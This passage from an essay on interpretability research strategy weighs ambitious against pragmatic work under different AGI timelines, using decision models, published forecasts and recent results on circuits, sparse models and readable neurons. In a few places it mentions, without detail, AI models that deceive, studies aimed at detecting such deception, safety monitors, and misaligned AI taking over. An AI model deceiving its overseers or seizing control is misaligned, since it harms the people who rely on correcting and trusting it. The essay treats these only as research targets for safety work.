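The numerator is the lead that ambitious work has if AGI is late, and the denominator is that lead plus the lead that pragmatic work has if AGI is early. Pragmatic work is the better choice when *p* is above *p*₀, so the more a researcher would give up in the late case by choosing pragmatic work, the more confident they have to be that AGI will come early.

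Ambitious programs need years, so *a*₂ should be larger than *a*₁. Tools for today's models may stop working on later ones, so *b*₂ is probably smaller than *b*₁. If both are true, a shorter forecast always shifts the comparison toward pragmatic work. The short argument is therefore right about the direction, but the shift may be too small to change which kind of work is better.

### An example with invented numbers

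The following numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Ambitious work succeeds with probability 0.02 if AGI is early and 0.20 if it is late. Pragmatic work helps with probability 0.5 if AGI is early and 0.3 if it is late. The table shows the break-even probability under four sets of assumptions.

| Assumption | Pragmatic lead if AGI is early | Ambitious lead if AGI is late | Pragmatic work wins when |
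|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious success is worth 10 times as much | 0.30 | 1.70 | *p* is above 0.85 |
| Ambitious success is worth 3 times as much | 0.44 | 0.30 | *p* is above about 0.41 |
| Worth 10 times as much, and early cases count three times as heavily | 0.90 | 1.70 | *p* is above about 0.65 |
| Worth 10 times as much, with a 0.10 chance of early success | −0.50 | 1.70 | Never |

When ambitious success is worth 10 times as much as pragmatic success, an ambitious project has an expected value of 0.2 if AGI comes early and 2.0 if it comes late. The corresponding values for a pragmatic project are 0.5 and 0.3. Choosing pragmatic work gains 0.3 in the early case and loses 1.7 in the late one, so it is the better choice only if early AGI is almost six times as likely as late AGI. A researcher who accepts these numbers and thinks AGI is 70% likely to come early should still do ambitious work.

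If ambitious success is worth only three times as much, the ambitious project's value drops to 0.06 in the early case and 0.6 in the late one. Pragmatic work then gains more in the early case than it loses in the late one, so it wins even if early arrival is somewhat less likely than not. Two researchers who both put the chance of early arrival at 60% would choose differently if one used a factor of 10 and the other a factor of 3, and arguing about AGI timelines would not resolve their disagreement.

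If a success of either kind counts three times as much when AGI arrives early, pragmatic work's advantage over ambitious work in that case triples, while the late case is unchanged. The researcher with the 70% forecast should then switch to pragmatic work.

Raising the chance of ambitious success in the early case from 0.02 to 0.10 has the largest effect. The ambitious project is then worth 1.0 in that case, twice as much as the pragmatic one, and it overtakes the pragmatic one once the chance passes 0.05. Since it was already ahead in the late case, even certainty that AGI will come early wouldn't favor pragmatic work. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance of a scientific breakthrough from a 6% chance, so there is good reason to distrust a firm answer derived from a forecast.

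By-products have a similar effect. Suppose an ambitious project that misses its main goal still has a 30% chance of producing a tool as good as a pragmatic one before an early AGI arrives. That adds about 0.3 to the ambitious project's early value and almost eliminates the pragmatic project's lead.

With the original chances, the date affects the choice only if ambitious success is worth between 1.5 and 25 times as much as pragmatic success. Below that range pragmatic work is better on any forecast, and above it ambitious work is. Much of the debate is about *V* and the chances of success. The comparison with a debugger in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is a reason to raise *V*. Nanda's loss of confidence in reverse-engineering lowers both chances of ambitious success. Hendrycks and Hiscott would put those chances near zero, which would make pragmatic work better whatever the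 date.

The break-even point also limits how much a better forecast is worth. With a factor of 10 and no extra weight on early cases, a researcher whose estimate of *p* rises from 20% to 60% still has no reason to change jobs. Forecasts matter more for decisions that are a matter of degree. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) models how fast a funder should spend money on AI risk. A funder who went from being nearly certain of medium timelines to being convinced of short ones would gain 40% in the model's measure of value by adopting the new best schedule. The gain from the opposite change would be 20%.

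### Whether early arrival should count for more

The factor of three in the example represents influence, or how much a success changes the outcome. People who study priorities in reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) have argued about this factor for more than a decade.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord first argued for waiting because people understand a distant threat less well than a close one. Someone could spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that the danger lay elsewhere. Ord thought that specific research done at the time could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. But work that builds a field or corrects its course could be worth ten times as much if done early, because its effects have longer to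 grow. The median respondent in the expert survey Ord used gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, about 25 years later.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) added uncertainty about when the danger will arrive. If it arrives soon, only people already working on it can help, whereas many more will have the chance if it arrives in fifty years. So if extra work has diminishing returns, it should achieve more if the danger arrives soon.

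Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). The ratio of their values is a product of three terms:

(*p*ₛ / *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ / *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ / *r*ₛ)

The first ratio compares how likely the two cases are. The *n* terms measure how relevant today's work would be in each case, which allows for nearsightedness. The *r* terms are the total resources people will have put into each problem by the time they need a solution. The *r* ratio is inverted because an extra unit of resources is worth less when the total is larger. When nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of work or ten thousand, Cotton-Barratt expects each doubling of effort to raise the chance of success by about the same amount. An extra year of work is then worth a tenth as much if the total is ten times as large.

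Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate three factors. The median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. On these figures, AI was only 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later, but a little extra work on the early case was still worth about three times as much as the same work on the later case.

That calculation assumes that work done now doesn't attract more work. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that both fields grow exponentially and a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. With a median ratio of 3, the result was 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between these results, and warned that replacing one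 person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. Multiplying the lowest answers for the direct calculation gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150.

Using these figures in the two-case model requires omitting the likelihoods, which *p* already covers, and the nearsightedness term, which overlaps with the chance that a tool is useful. That leaves a weight of 10 from the direct calculation or 3 from the one with growth. If ambitious success is worth 10 times as much, a weight of 10 lowers the break-even probability from 0.85 to 0.36, and a weight of 3 lowers it to the 0.65 in the table. The figures are guesses from 2015 about much longer periods, so they show little beyond how sensitive the break-even probability is to the weight.

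A recent essay from the funder Coefficient Giving, *Timelines to what?*, also uses a factor of three. Its baseline is the influence work would have if the important decisions about AI came between 2029 and 2036. It triples that influence if the decisions come before 2029 and divides it by three if they come after 2036. The factors are based on the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the essay says they are quite possibly "totally wrong".

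The essay considers a two-year master's degree that would make a policy worker 40% more effective until 2036. It uses a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that 15% of what matters will happen before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036. A student would miss the 15% but gain 40% of the 45%, or 18 points, so the degree is slightly better than starting work. Under the same forecast, but with the extra weight on early decisions, the student would miss about 44% and gain about 17 points, so starting work immediately is better.

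The essay also questions what the forecast should be about. Developers and governments will make some important decisions before AI reaches any particular level and others afterward, so a monitor that is ready a year after AGI could still influence some of the later ones. In the two-case model, *p* should therefore be the share of what can still be influenced that falls in the early period, which may differ from the chance that AGI arrives in that period.

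The argument against giving short timelines extra weight is that people may be unable to change much in so little time. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists a version of this argument under "playing to your outs", a card-game phrase for playing as if the cards you need will come. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may conclude that humanity's best chances lie in longer timelines, and focus on those.

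If the chance of a good outcome, *q*, rises with effort along an S-shaped logistic curve, a small amount of extra effort raises it in proportion to *q*(1 − *q*). That product is 0.25 when *q* is 50% and about 0.05 when *q* is 5%, so the same effort would achieve about five times as much in the first case. If early arrival meant odds as poor as 5%, its weight could fall below one. At a weight of one third, the break-even probability in the example with a factor of 10 would rise to 0.94.

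Optimists should give more weight than pessimists to the possibility that AI arrives early. Delaney notes that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the remaining danger may come from unusually early arrival, when people are least prepared. Two researchers with the same timeline could therefore weight early cases very differently if one is more optimistic.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds a point that both sides had neglected, which is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to go well. The note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its estimates put the value of the future 30% to 50% higher in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a very early and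 rapid transition makes it easier for a small group to seize power. They put the 2045 case below the 2035 case, largely because authoritarian governments would have more influence by then. If this is right, a weight of 3 on early cases shrinks to between 2 and 2.3, and the break-even probability rises back from 0.65 to between 0.71 and 0.74. The two people who made the estimates say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

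Some of these arguments are easy to count twice. The model already includes "there's too little time to finish" as a low chance of success, so it shouldn't also lower the weight, which covers only what finished work would achieve. Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on early cases are somewhat stronger overall, and suggests acting on a date by which AI has about a 30% chance of arriving. A weight somewhat above one looks reasonable for people who can start immediately, though it rests more on judgment than on data. A weight of 10 needs as much justification as the forecast, since it can change the answer just as much.

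### Why a field should do both

The two-case model compares single projects, so it always favors one over the other. A field with hundreds of people also has to consider that the tenth person to study a problem usually adds more than the hundredth.

If returns diminish as Cotton-Barratt described, the value one more person adds to a problem is inversely proportional to the number already working on it. The best division of the field is then the one where an extra person would add as much to ambitious work as to pragmatic work, which happens when the ratio of people matches the ratio of the model's expected values. With ambitious success worth 10 times as much and *p* at 0.5, ambitious work has an expected value of 1.1 and pragmatic work 0.4, so the best division puts 1.1 / 1.5, or 73%, of the field's people on ambitious work.

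| Chance that AGI is early | Best ambitious share if success is worth 10 times as much | Best ambitious share if success is worth 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 83% | 59% |
| 0.50 | 73% | 45% |
| 0.80 | 55% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 37% | 15% |

At the break-even probability, the best division of researchers is half ambitious and half pragmatic. A change in the forecast shifts some researchers from one approach to the other, but never all of them. Even with a 95% chance of early arrival and the lower value for ambitious success, about one researcher in seven should still do ambitious work. The exact shares come from invented numbers, but the best division would change gradually with any numbers as long as returns diminish.

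Returns don't always diminish, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that assuming they do strongly affects the results. Ambitious interpretability might need a critical mass of researchers. If thirty people could explain a large model in ten years but ten people could never do it, assigning ten would waste their work, and the field should assign either thirty or none. Partial results make this less likely, because a method that explains part of a network can help whoever works on the next part.

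Cotton-Barratt recommends a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late AI arrival rather than one strategy meant to handle both well. This advice suits interpretability, where a single project that tries to meet both ambitious and pragmatic standards may do poorly on each. Some work falls in between, such as the AI assistants proposed in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, so a portfolio limited to the two categories would leave out some good options.

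### What can wait

The model also treats the choice as permanent, although researchers can change direction as they learn more about when AGI will arrive. Delaney thinks it is easier to switch from preparing for early AGI to preparing for late AGI than the reverse, because a longer timeline leaves time to make a new plan.

Suppose a researcher starts with pragmatic work and, if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of the early period, switches to ambitious work with half the original chance of late success. With the factor of 10, the pragmatic start is worth 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 in the late case, compared with 2.0 for doing ambitious work throughout. The break-even probability falls from 0.85 to 0.70. If switching didn't reduce the chance of late success, starting with pragmatic work would be better on any forecast.

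Skills probably carry over quite well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a researcher with a hypothesis about why a model behaves as it does. Designing a good experiment on the model's activations and choosing a small, precise change to its prompt require much the same care about other possible explanations. Someone who had spent four years investigating deception in large models would still know how to test a claim about a network, but would know less about the mathematics of circuits than someone who had spent those years studying it.

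Results may be harder to postpone than careers, because some stages of research can't start until earlier ones finish. Ord calls this problem "serial depth" and compares it to building a skyscraper floor by floor. Gao's plan to make an interpretable GPT-1 before an interpretable GPT-2 has this structure. If the work has six stages of two years each, a field that starts in 2031 can't finish before 2043, however many people it hires. Pragmatic work in the meantime would shorten the wait only if it completed some of the same stages.

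Ord was less certain of serial depth than of the other effects. Examples from business suggested that it required people to start a couple of years ahead at most, and it was unclear how to balance this against the risk of working on the wrong problem. Nobody knows how many stages ambitious interpretability has. But keeping the sequence going may take only a modest number of people, since adding staff can't make one stage begin before the previous one ends. Serial depth is therefore a good reason to keep some ambitious groups running under short timelines, but a weaker reason to make them large.

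Long projects also lose less value to the risk of early AI than many people assume. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord considers writing a book that would take about five years to have an effect. Ord puts the chance that transformative AI arrives in that time at about one in five. Transformative AI here means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and could double the rate of scientific progress. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, so it has to be only 1.25 times as valuable as a quick project to be the better choice. If cases where AI arrives within the five years count three times as heavily, the book has to be 1.75 times as valuable.

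Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best option about half the time after they considered AI timelines. This supports ambitious interpretability only in part, because an experienced author can be fairly sure of finishing a book, while a team trying to explain a large model may fail even with unlimited time. In the invented example, ambitious work fails four times out of five when AGI is late. The chance that the work never succeeds can easily matter more than the chance that it succeeds too late.

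Sometimes the best plan is to wait for better models to study. Nanda and colleagues think it is extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, but that too little is known about what such models will look like to study the problem productively now. When today's models offer only very poor proxy tasks, as they do here, Nanda and colleagues usually prefer to wait until AI has advanced.

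Whether to wait depends on how much more valuable the later research would be and how likely it is to come too late. If it would be ten times as valuable, as Ord suggested in 2014 for some research, waiting is worthwhile unless the chance of being too late is above 90%. If it would be only 25% more valuable, waiting is a mistake once that chance passes 20%. Short timelines therefore matter far more when the gain from waiting is small. A researcher can also wait on one problem while working on another.

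Funders can wait too, and earn a return on their money while they do. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an early model, recommended keeping all capital invested if AGI was very unlikely within the decade, and spending about 3% of capital a year once the median date for AGI was within a few decades. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively recommended at least 5% a year and up to 35% in some cases, and estimated that funders concerned about AI risk were then spending at most 3%. These models cover all spending on AI safety, so they can help a funder decide how fast to spend, but not how much of the money should go to ambitious interpretability.

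### Advice to one researcher and advice to a field

In the earlier example, 150 people do ambitious work and 50 do pragmatic work. If *p* is 0.5 and ambitious success is worth 10 times as much as pragmatic success, the model's best division of these 200 people is about 147 to 53. Most of them should do ambitious work, as they already do, but the next researcher should choose pragmatic work because an extra person there adds slightly more. After five newcomers have done so, the sixth should do ambitious work.

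Whether the Google DeepMind team's advice is right for the next researcher depends on how many people already do each kind of work, as well as on AGI timelines. Someone who expects AGI in three years may still have good reason to do ambitious work if 95% of the field is already doing pragmatic work.

Personal differences can easily outweigh such small gaps. If a mathematician would be three times as productive on circuits as on monitors, an extra few percent of value per pragmatic researcher should not change their choice. Delaney suggests that people should specialize in different timelines even when they agree on the forecast, with staff at leading AI companies focusing more on very early arrival and high-school students on later arrival. By the same reasoning, a researcher with access to an unreleased model has more to offer in the early case than a student who will finish a doctorate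 in 2031.

Researchers may also choose the work they are least likely to regret, which *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, lists as a mistake when another plan would have more impact. In the example, ambitious work fails 98% of the time if AGI is early and 80% if it is late, so anyone who mainly wants to avoid a wasted decade will choose pragmatic work on almost any forecast. Cotton-Barratt worried about the same motive in 2015 but expected it to push the other way, because AI seemed unlikely to arrive soon and few people wanted to spend twenty years preparing for something that would probably look silly in retrospect.

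Among people who work on AI risk, early AI seems less neglected than it was, which weakens the case for giving it extra weight. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says he thinks governments and academics should prepare more for early AI, but that specialists already prepare for it heavily and may even be betting on it. He admits that it is hard to know what the whole community is working on, and the same uncertainty applies to interpretability.

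Funders, unlike researchers, can support many projects at once and don't have to do the work themselves. Forethought concludes that people working to prevent an AI takeover should focus on scenarios where AI arrives soon if they have the right expertise and can start immediately, because skilled labor will be scarce in those scenarios. It advises funders to focus on scenarios where AI arrives closer to 2035, because they would have time to build new organizations and might be able to pay for large amounts of AI labor. So even with the same forecast, a researcher could be right to build monitors and a funder could be right to pay for a ten-year study of circuits.

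## Whether full understanding could arrive in time

The two-case model used an invented 2% chance that ambitious work succeeds before an early AGI. A better estimate would compare the time left before AGI with the time researchers need to reach full understanding. Forecasts of the time left differ by more than a decade. Few people have tried to forecast the time needed, so the best guide is what researchers have explained so far.

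### How much time is left

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timelines in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months. He thinks automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

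Two weeks later he hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*. They disagree most about whether AI could improve itself very quickly without more chips. Better AI would make AI research more efficient, which would lead to still better AI, and this loop might produce about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

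Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has a timeline closer to Kokotajlo's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view, which includes a one-in-three chance of extremely powerful AI within a year if nobody slows down.

| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Date or probability |
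|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Fully automated AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same explosion before 2029 | About 20% |
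| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, without a slowdown | One in three within a year |

None of these is a forecast of AGI itself. AI research is one field, so AI could automate it before matching people at most other intellectual work. Full automation requires more than AGI, since AI could match people at most intellectual work while people still do many jobs. AGI could therefore arrive well before 2040 even if Erdil is right.

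Suppose that in January 2027 one team starts a two-year project to build a monitor, and another starts a ten-year project to explain a large model. The monitor would be ready at the end of 2028 and the explanation at the end of 2036. On Erdil's forecast, both would probably finish before full automation. On Patel's, the explanation would be about six years late. On Kokotajlo's, even the monitor would have a less-than-even chance of being ready before the explosion. Which forecast is right can also change which project is better. If an ambitious success is worth three times as much as a pragmatic one, the break-even probability is 41%, which lies between Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50%.

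Recent experience is a reason to take the earlier dates seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that forecasts would have been fairly accurate if they had allowed six to 18 months for what company leaders expected in six.

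Some of the forecasts were off by years or decades. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

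Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics and programming, where answers are relatively easy to check. Most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The record is therefore stronger evidence for early automation of AI research than for early full automation. It also doesn't justify making every current forecast earlier. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate by the end of 2025, after he had corrected his mistakes, and others may have done the same.

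The mathematics survey should also make people less sure that ambitious interpretability needs decades. The experts were wrong by 28 years about how long a research problem would take, and those who expect slow progress in interpretability could be making a similar mistake.

### From one kind of sentence to sparse circuits

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". They traced this skill to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to keep later heads from attending to "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name into the answer. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

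This was a big advance at the time, since earlier explanations had mostly covered toy networks or much simpler behavior. But the circuit explained one narrow skill, tested on sentences built from templates, in a model with a little over 100 million parameters, and it left 13% of the preference unexplained. When the team disabled the usual heads, backup heads also took over, an effect called self-repair.

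OpenAI's sparse models of November 2025 are easier to interpret because almost all of their weights are zero. After each training update, the program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It keeps fewer weights as training goes on, until about one in a thousand remains in the sparsest models.

To find a circuit, the researchers chose a task with two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. They gave each node (a neuron or another single unit of the network) a switch, then trained the switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping the task error below a fixed limit. A switched-off node stays at its average activation instead of dropping to zero, so it contributes no information about the current input but doesn't disturb the rest of the network more than necessary.

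Researchers tested whether a circuit was faithful to the model by running the circuit alone and then running the model without it. A circuit can pass both tests even if the researchers' explanation of how it works is wrong, so the best evidence for the explanation is a correct prediction about something they haven't yet tried.

They made such a prediction for a task in which the model must close a Python list with either one bracket or two. The circuit detects the opening brackets but averages that signal over the preceding text, rather than counting the brackets as a person would. The researchers therefore predicted, correctly, that a longer list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets.

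Across 20 tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those the same method found in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. A person can draw and check a circuit with a dozen nodes, but usually not one with 200.

A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as an ordinary model with similar abilities. If a leading model costs $1 billion to train, a sparse equivalent would cost at least $100 billion. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply full grids of numbers and run little faster when most of the entries are zero. OpenAI's researchers also hadn't found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model readable.

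Researchers have tried to avoid replacing commercial models with sparse ones by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small translators between the two models' activations. If the translation is good, they can find the relevant part of the sparse model, change it, and carry the change over to the ordinary model. This looks more practical than replacement, but the results are preliminary, and translation errors would limit how far anyone could trust the explanation.

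Between 2022 and 2025, researchers went from a circuit of 26 attention heads that explained most of one skill to much smaller circuits that passed stricter tests on simple tasks. They did not explain a whole language model in either case, and twenty tasks about Python are a tiny part of even a small model's abilities.

### Networks with a few hundred parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts from whole networks instead of single tasks. In January 2026, after the debate between Google DeepMind's team and Gao, it released AlgZoo, a set of challenges for anyone with an ambitious vision of interpretability. AlgZoo's models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC thinks researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability have spent too much effort on partly understanding extremely complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex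 ones. It argues that explaining a model with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become pretty easy before anyone can fully explain one with billions.

One family of AlgZoo networks reads a list of numbers one at a time and must identify which was the second largest. A network with *d* memory units that reads *n* numbers has *d* + *d*² + *dn* parameters. The network with two units that reads two numbers has 10 parameters, and ARC calculated its error rate from its weights. The largest network ARC believed it more or less fully understood has four units, reads three numbers and has 32 parameters. The next one ARC worked hard on has 16 units, reads ten numbers and has 432 parameters, and ARC had not fully explained it by January 2026.

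Experts could fail to explain such a small network, even though other people have explained parts of GPT-2, because ARC's standard is stricter. Wang and colleagues could leave 13% unexplained, but ARC wants the explanation to account for the network's mistakes as well as its successes, precisely enough to compete with running the network.

For example, suppose a network is right 95% of the time. If researchers estimate its accuracy by running it on *n* random inputs, the typical error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / *n*), or about 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 inputs. An explanation is as good as sampling if an algorithm can use it to estimate the accuracy as closely with no more computing than those 10,000 runs. "It remembers the two largest numbers so far" may be a fair description of what the network does, but it would fail this test because it implies an accuracy of 100%.

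In its work on rare failures in language models, ARC has studied larger models but hasn't gained a fuller understanding of them. Wu and Hilton tested ways to estimate how often transformers with up to four layers would produce a particular unlikely token. One method searches for inputs that lead to the token, then corrects the estimate for having sought them out. The other extrapolates from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't need to find an input that produces the token. Both methods did better than plain sampling, but the search did better than the extrapolation.

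That is useful progress for anyone who wants to measure rare failures today. It's less encouraging for ARC's long-term plan, which needs good estimates even when a search finds nothing. But the extrapolation method used fairly simple statistics rather than a full explanation of the network, so a better explanation might reverse the result.

ARC has also studied networks with random weights. An algorithm can estimate the output of these networks without running any inputs, by tracking how the average, spread and other statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. Trained networks are harder because training creates relationships between weights that would be extremely unlikely by chance. For instance, an algorithm that overlooked the two nearly equal coefficients in the 10-parameter network would have misjudged its error rate.

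How much researchers still have to understand depends on what they count. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote in October 2026 that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The table below shows how often the amount researchers understand would have to double, starting in December 2026, to reach three goals. The calculations are based on a figure of exactly 0.01% and the assumption that ARC's record is still 32 parameters.

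| Starting point and goal | Doublings needed | To finish by the end of 2030 | To finish by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 32 parameters to the size of GPT-1 (117 million) | 22 | One every 2.2 months | One every 5 months |
| From 32 parameters to a trillion | 35 | One every 1.4 months | One every 3.1 months |
| From 0.01% of a leading model to all of it | 13 | One every 3.7 months | One every 8.2 months |

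Nobody has measured the rate, and progress may not double steadily. If ARC finds a general algorithm that turns weights into good estimates, it might work on a large network soon after it works on a small one. Large networks may also repeat the same patterns many times, so that explaining one copy explains many. But judging by the table, full understanding by 2030 seems unlikely without a breakthrough of this kind or a lot of help from AI. Amodei's range of five to ten years from April 2025 was for a reliable way to find problems, which is much less ambitious than any of these goals.

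### What readable neurons would change

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata gave a reason to think the remaining work is easier than it looks. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Based on audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

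Cammarata also reexamined the old evidence. He now thinks the neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share. The researchers who first studied that model could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. When Cammarata retrained it with the same size and data but ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

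He explains that most neurons that still look confusing grow by adding related functions. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions.

Cammarata warns against relying too much on the 90% figure, which depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations researchers include. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages. Even if the figure is right, the remainder is large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles, and 2–4% of those is 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

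Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire tested the idea more rigorously in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents study neurons in another Qwen model and describe each in words. A second AI used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, because the description "place names in the American West" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text even if the neuron responded only to Colorado.

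In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron with its description. They switched off the neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then supplied the activations that an AI had inferred from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. The result applies to strong activations, where neurons have most of their influence and descriptions are most accurate. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that they understood what the neurons respond to.

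Anthropic's work in November looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that contributes the name "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John the Evangelist. The two subjects have almost nothing in common, so a list of texts that activate the neuron would look incoherent, but its contribution is the same in both cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to follow information through a model.

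If these findings hold up, researchers wouldn't need to train an SAE to translate the network before studying it, and their explanations wouldn't inherit the SAE's errors. Arora and colleagues had already found in January that neurons were as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. Working directly with neurons would reduce the time needed for a parts list, which was one of the big obstacles in Olah's 2023 plan.

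The list doesn't explain how the parts produce complex behavior. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the process was still readable, but recalling a fact is much simpler than deciding to deceive someone over a week of work. Small uncertainties also add up. If each neuron independently has a 1% chance of contributing two unrelated concepts, a computation with 100 neurons has a 63% chance of including at least one that does.

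Researchers would still have many neurons to explain. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer, the model's error rose by 2.9%, but that still leaves 320 neurons to explain in every layer for every token. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to other models and found that the share of neurons needed in the Gemma 3 family falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rises. Each new generation of larger models could therefore add to the work even as its individual neurons become easier to read.

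The connections between neurons may be harder to interpret than the neurons themselves. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees that neurons probably don't store unrelated features on top of one another, partly because doing so would create too much noise. But she expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, the shared channel through which layers pass information. Researchers would then still have to deal with the accidental connections that Turner and colleagues studied. So Cammarata could be right about most neurons while the field is still far from explaining what they do together.

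Chris Potts of Stanford thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. The first criticism has become less convincing since the November papers tested parts of the idea in different models with different methods. The second is harder to answer. Hilton shares it and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. A complete and correct description of every neuron would be a great achievement, but researchers would still have to explain the computations.

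### When AI does the research

AI can describe thousands of neurons faster than people can, and it may soon do much of the rest of the work. But the same AI also helps companies build more capable models. Suppose that at today's pace, full understanding needs *N* more years and dangerous AI is *L* years away. If automation speeds up interpretability by a factor of *i* and AI progress by a factor of *c*, researchers finish in time only if:

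*N* / *i* ≤ *L* / *c*, or equivalently *i* / *c* ≥ *N* / *L*

If interpretability has ten years of work left and five years to do it in, it must speed up twice as much as AI progress to finish in time. If automation makes both ten times as fast, the work will take one year but researchers will have only six months, so it will still finish too late.

AI progress has begun to speed up. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to Patel, METR concluded after three months inside the company that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI. Neither figure is specific to interpretability, so neither gives a value for *i*.

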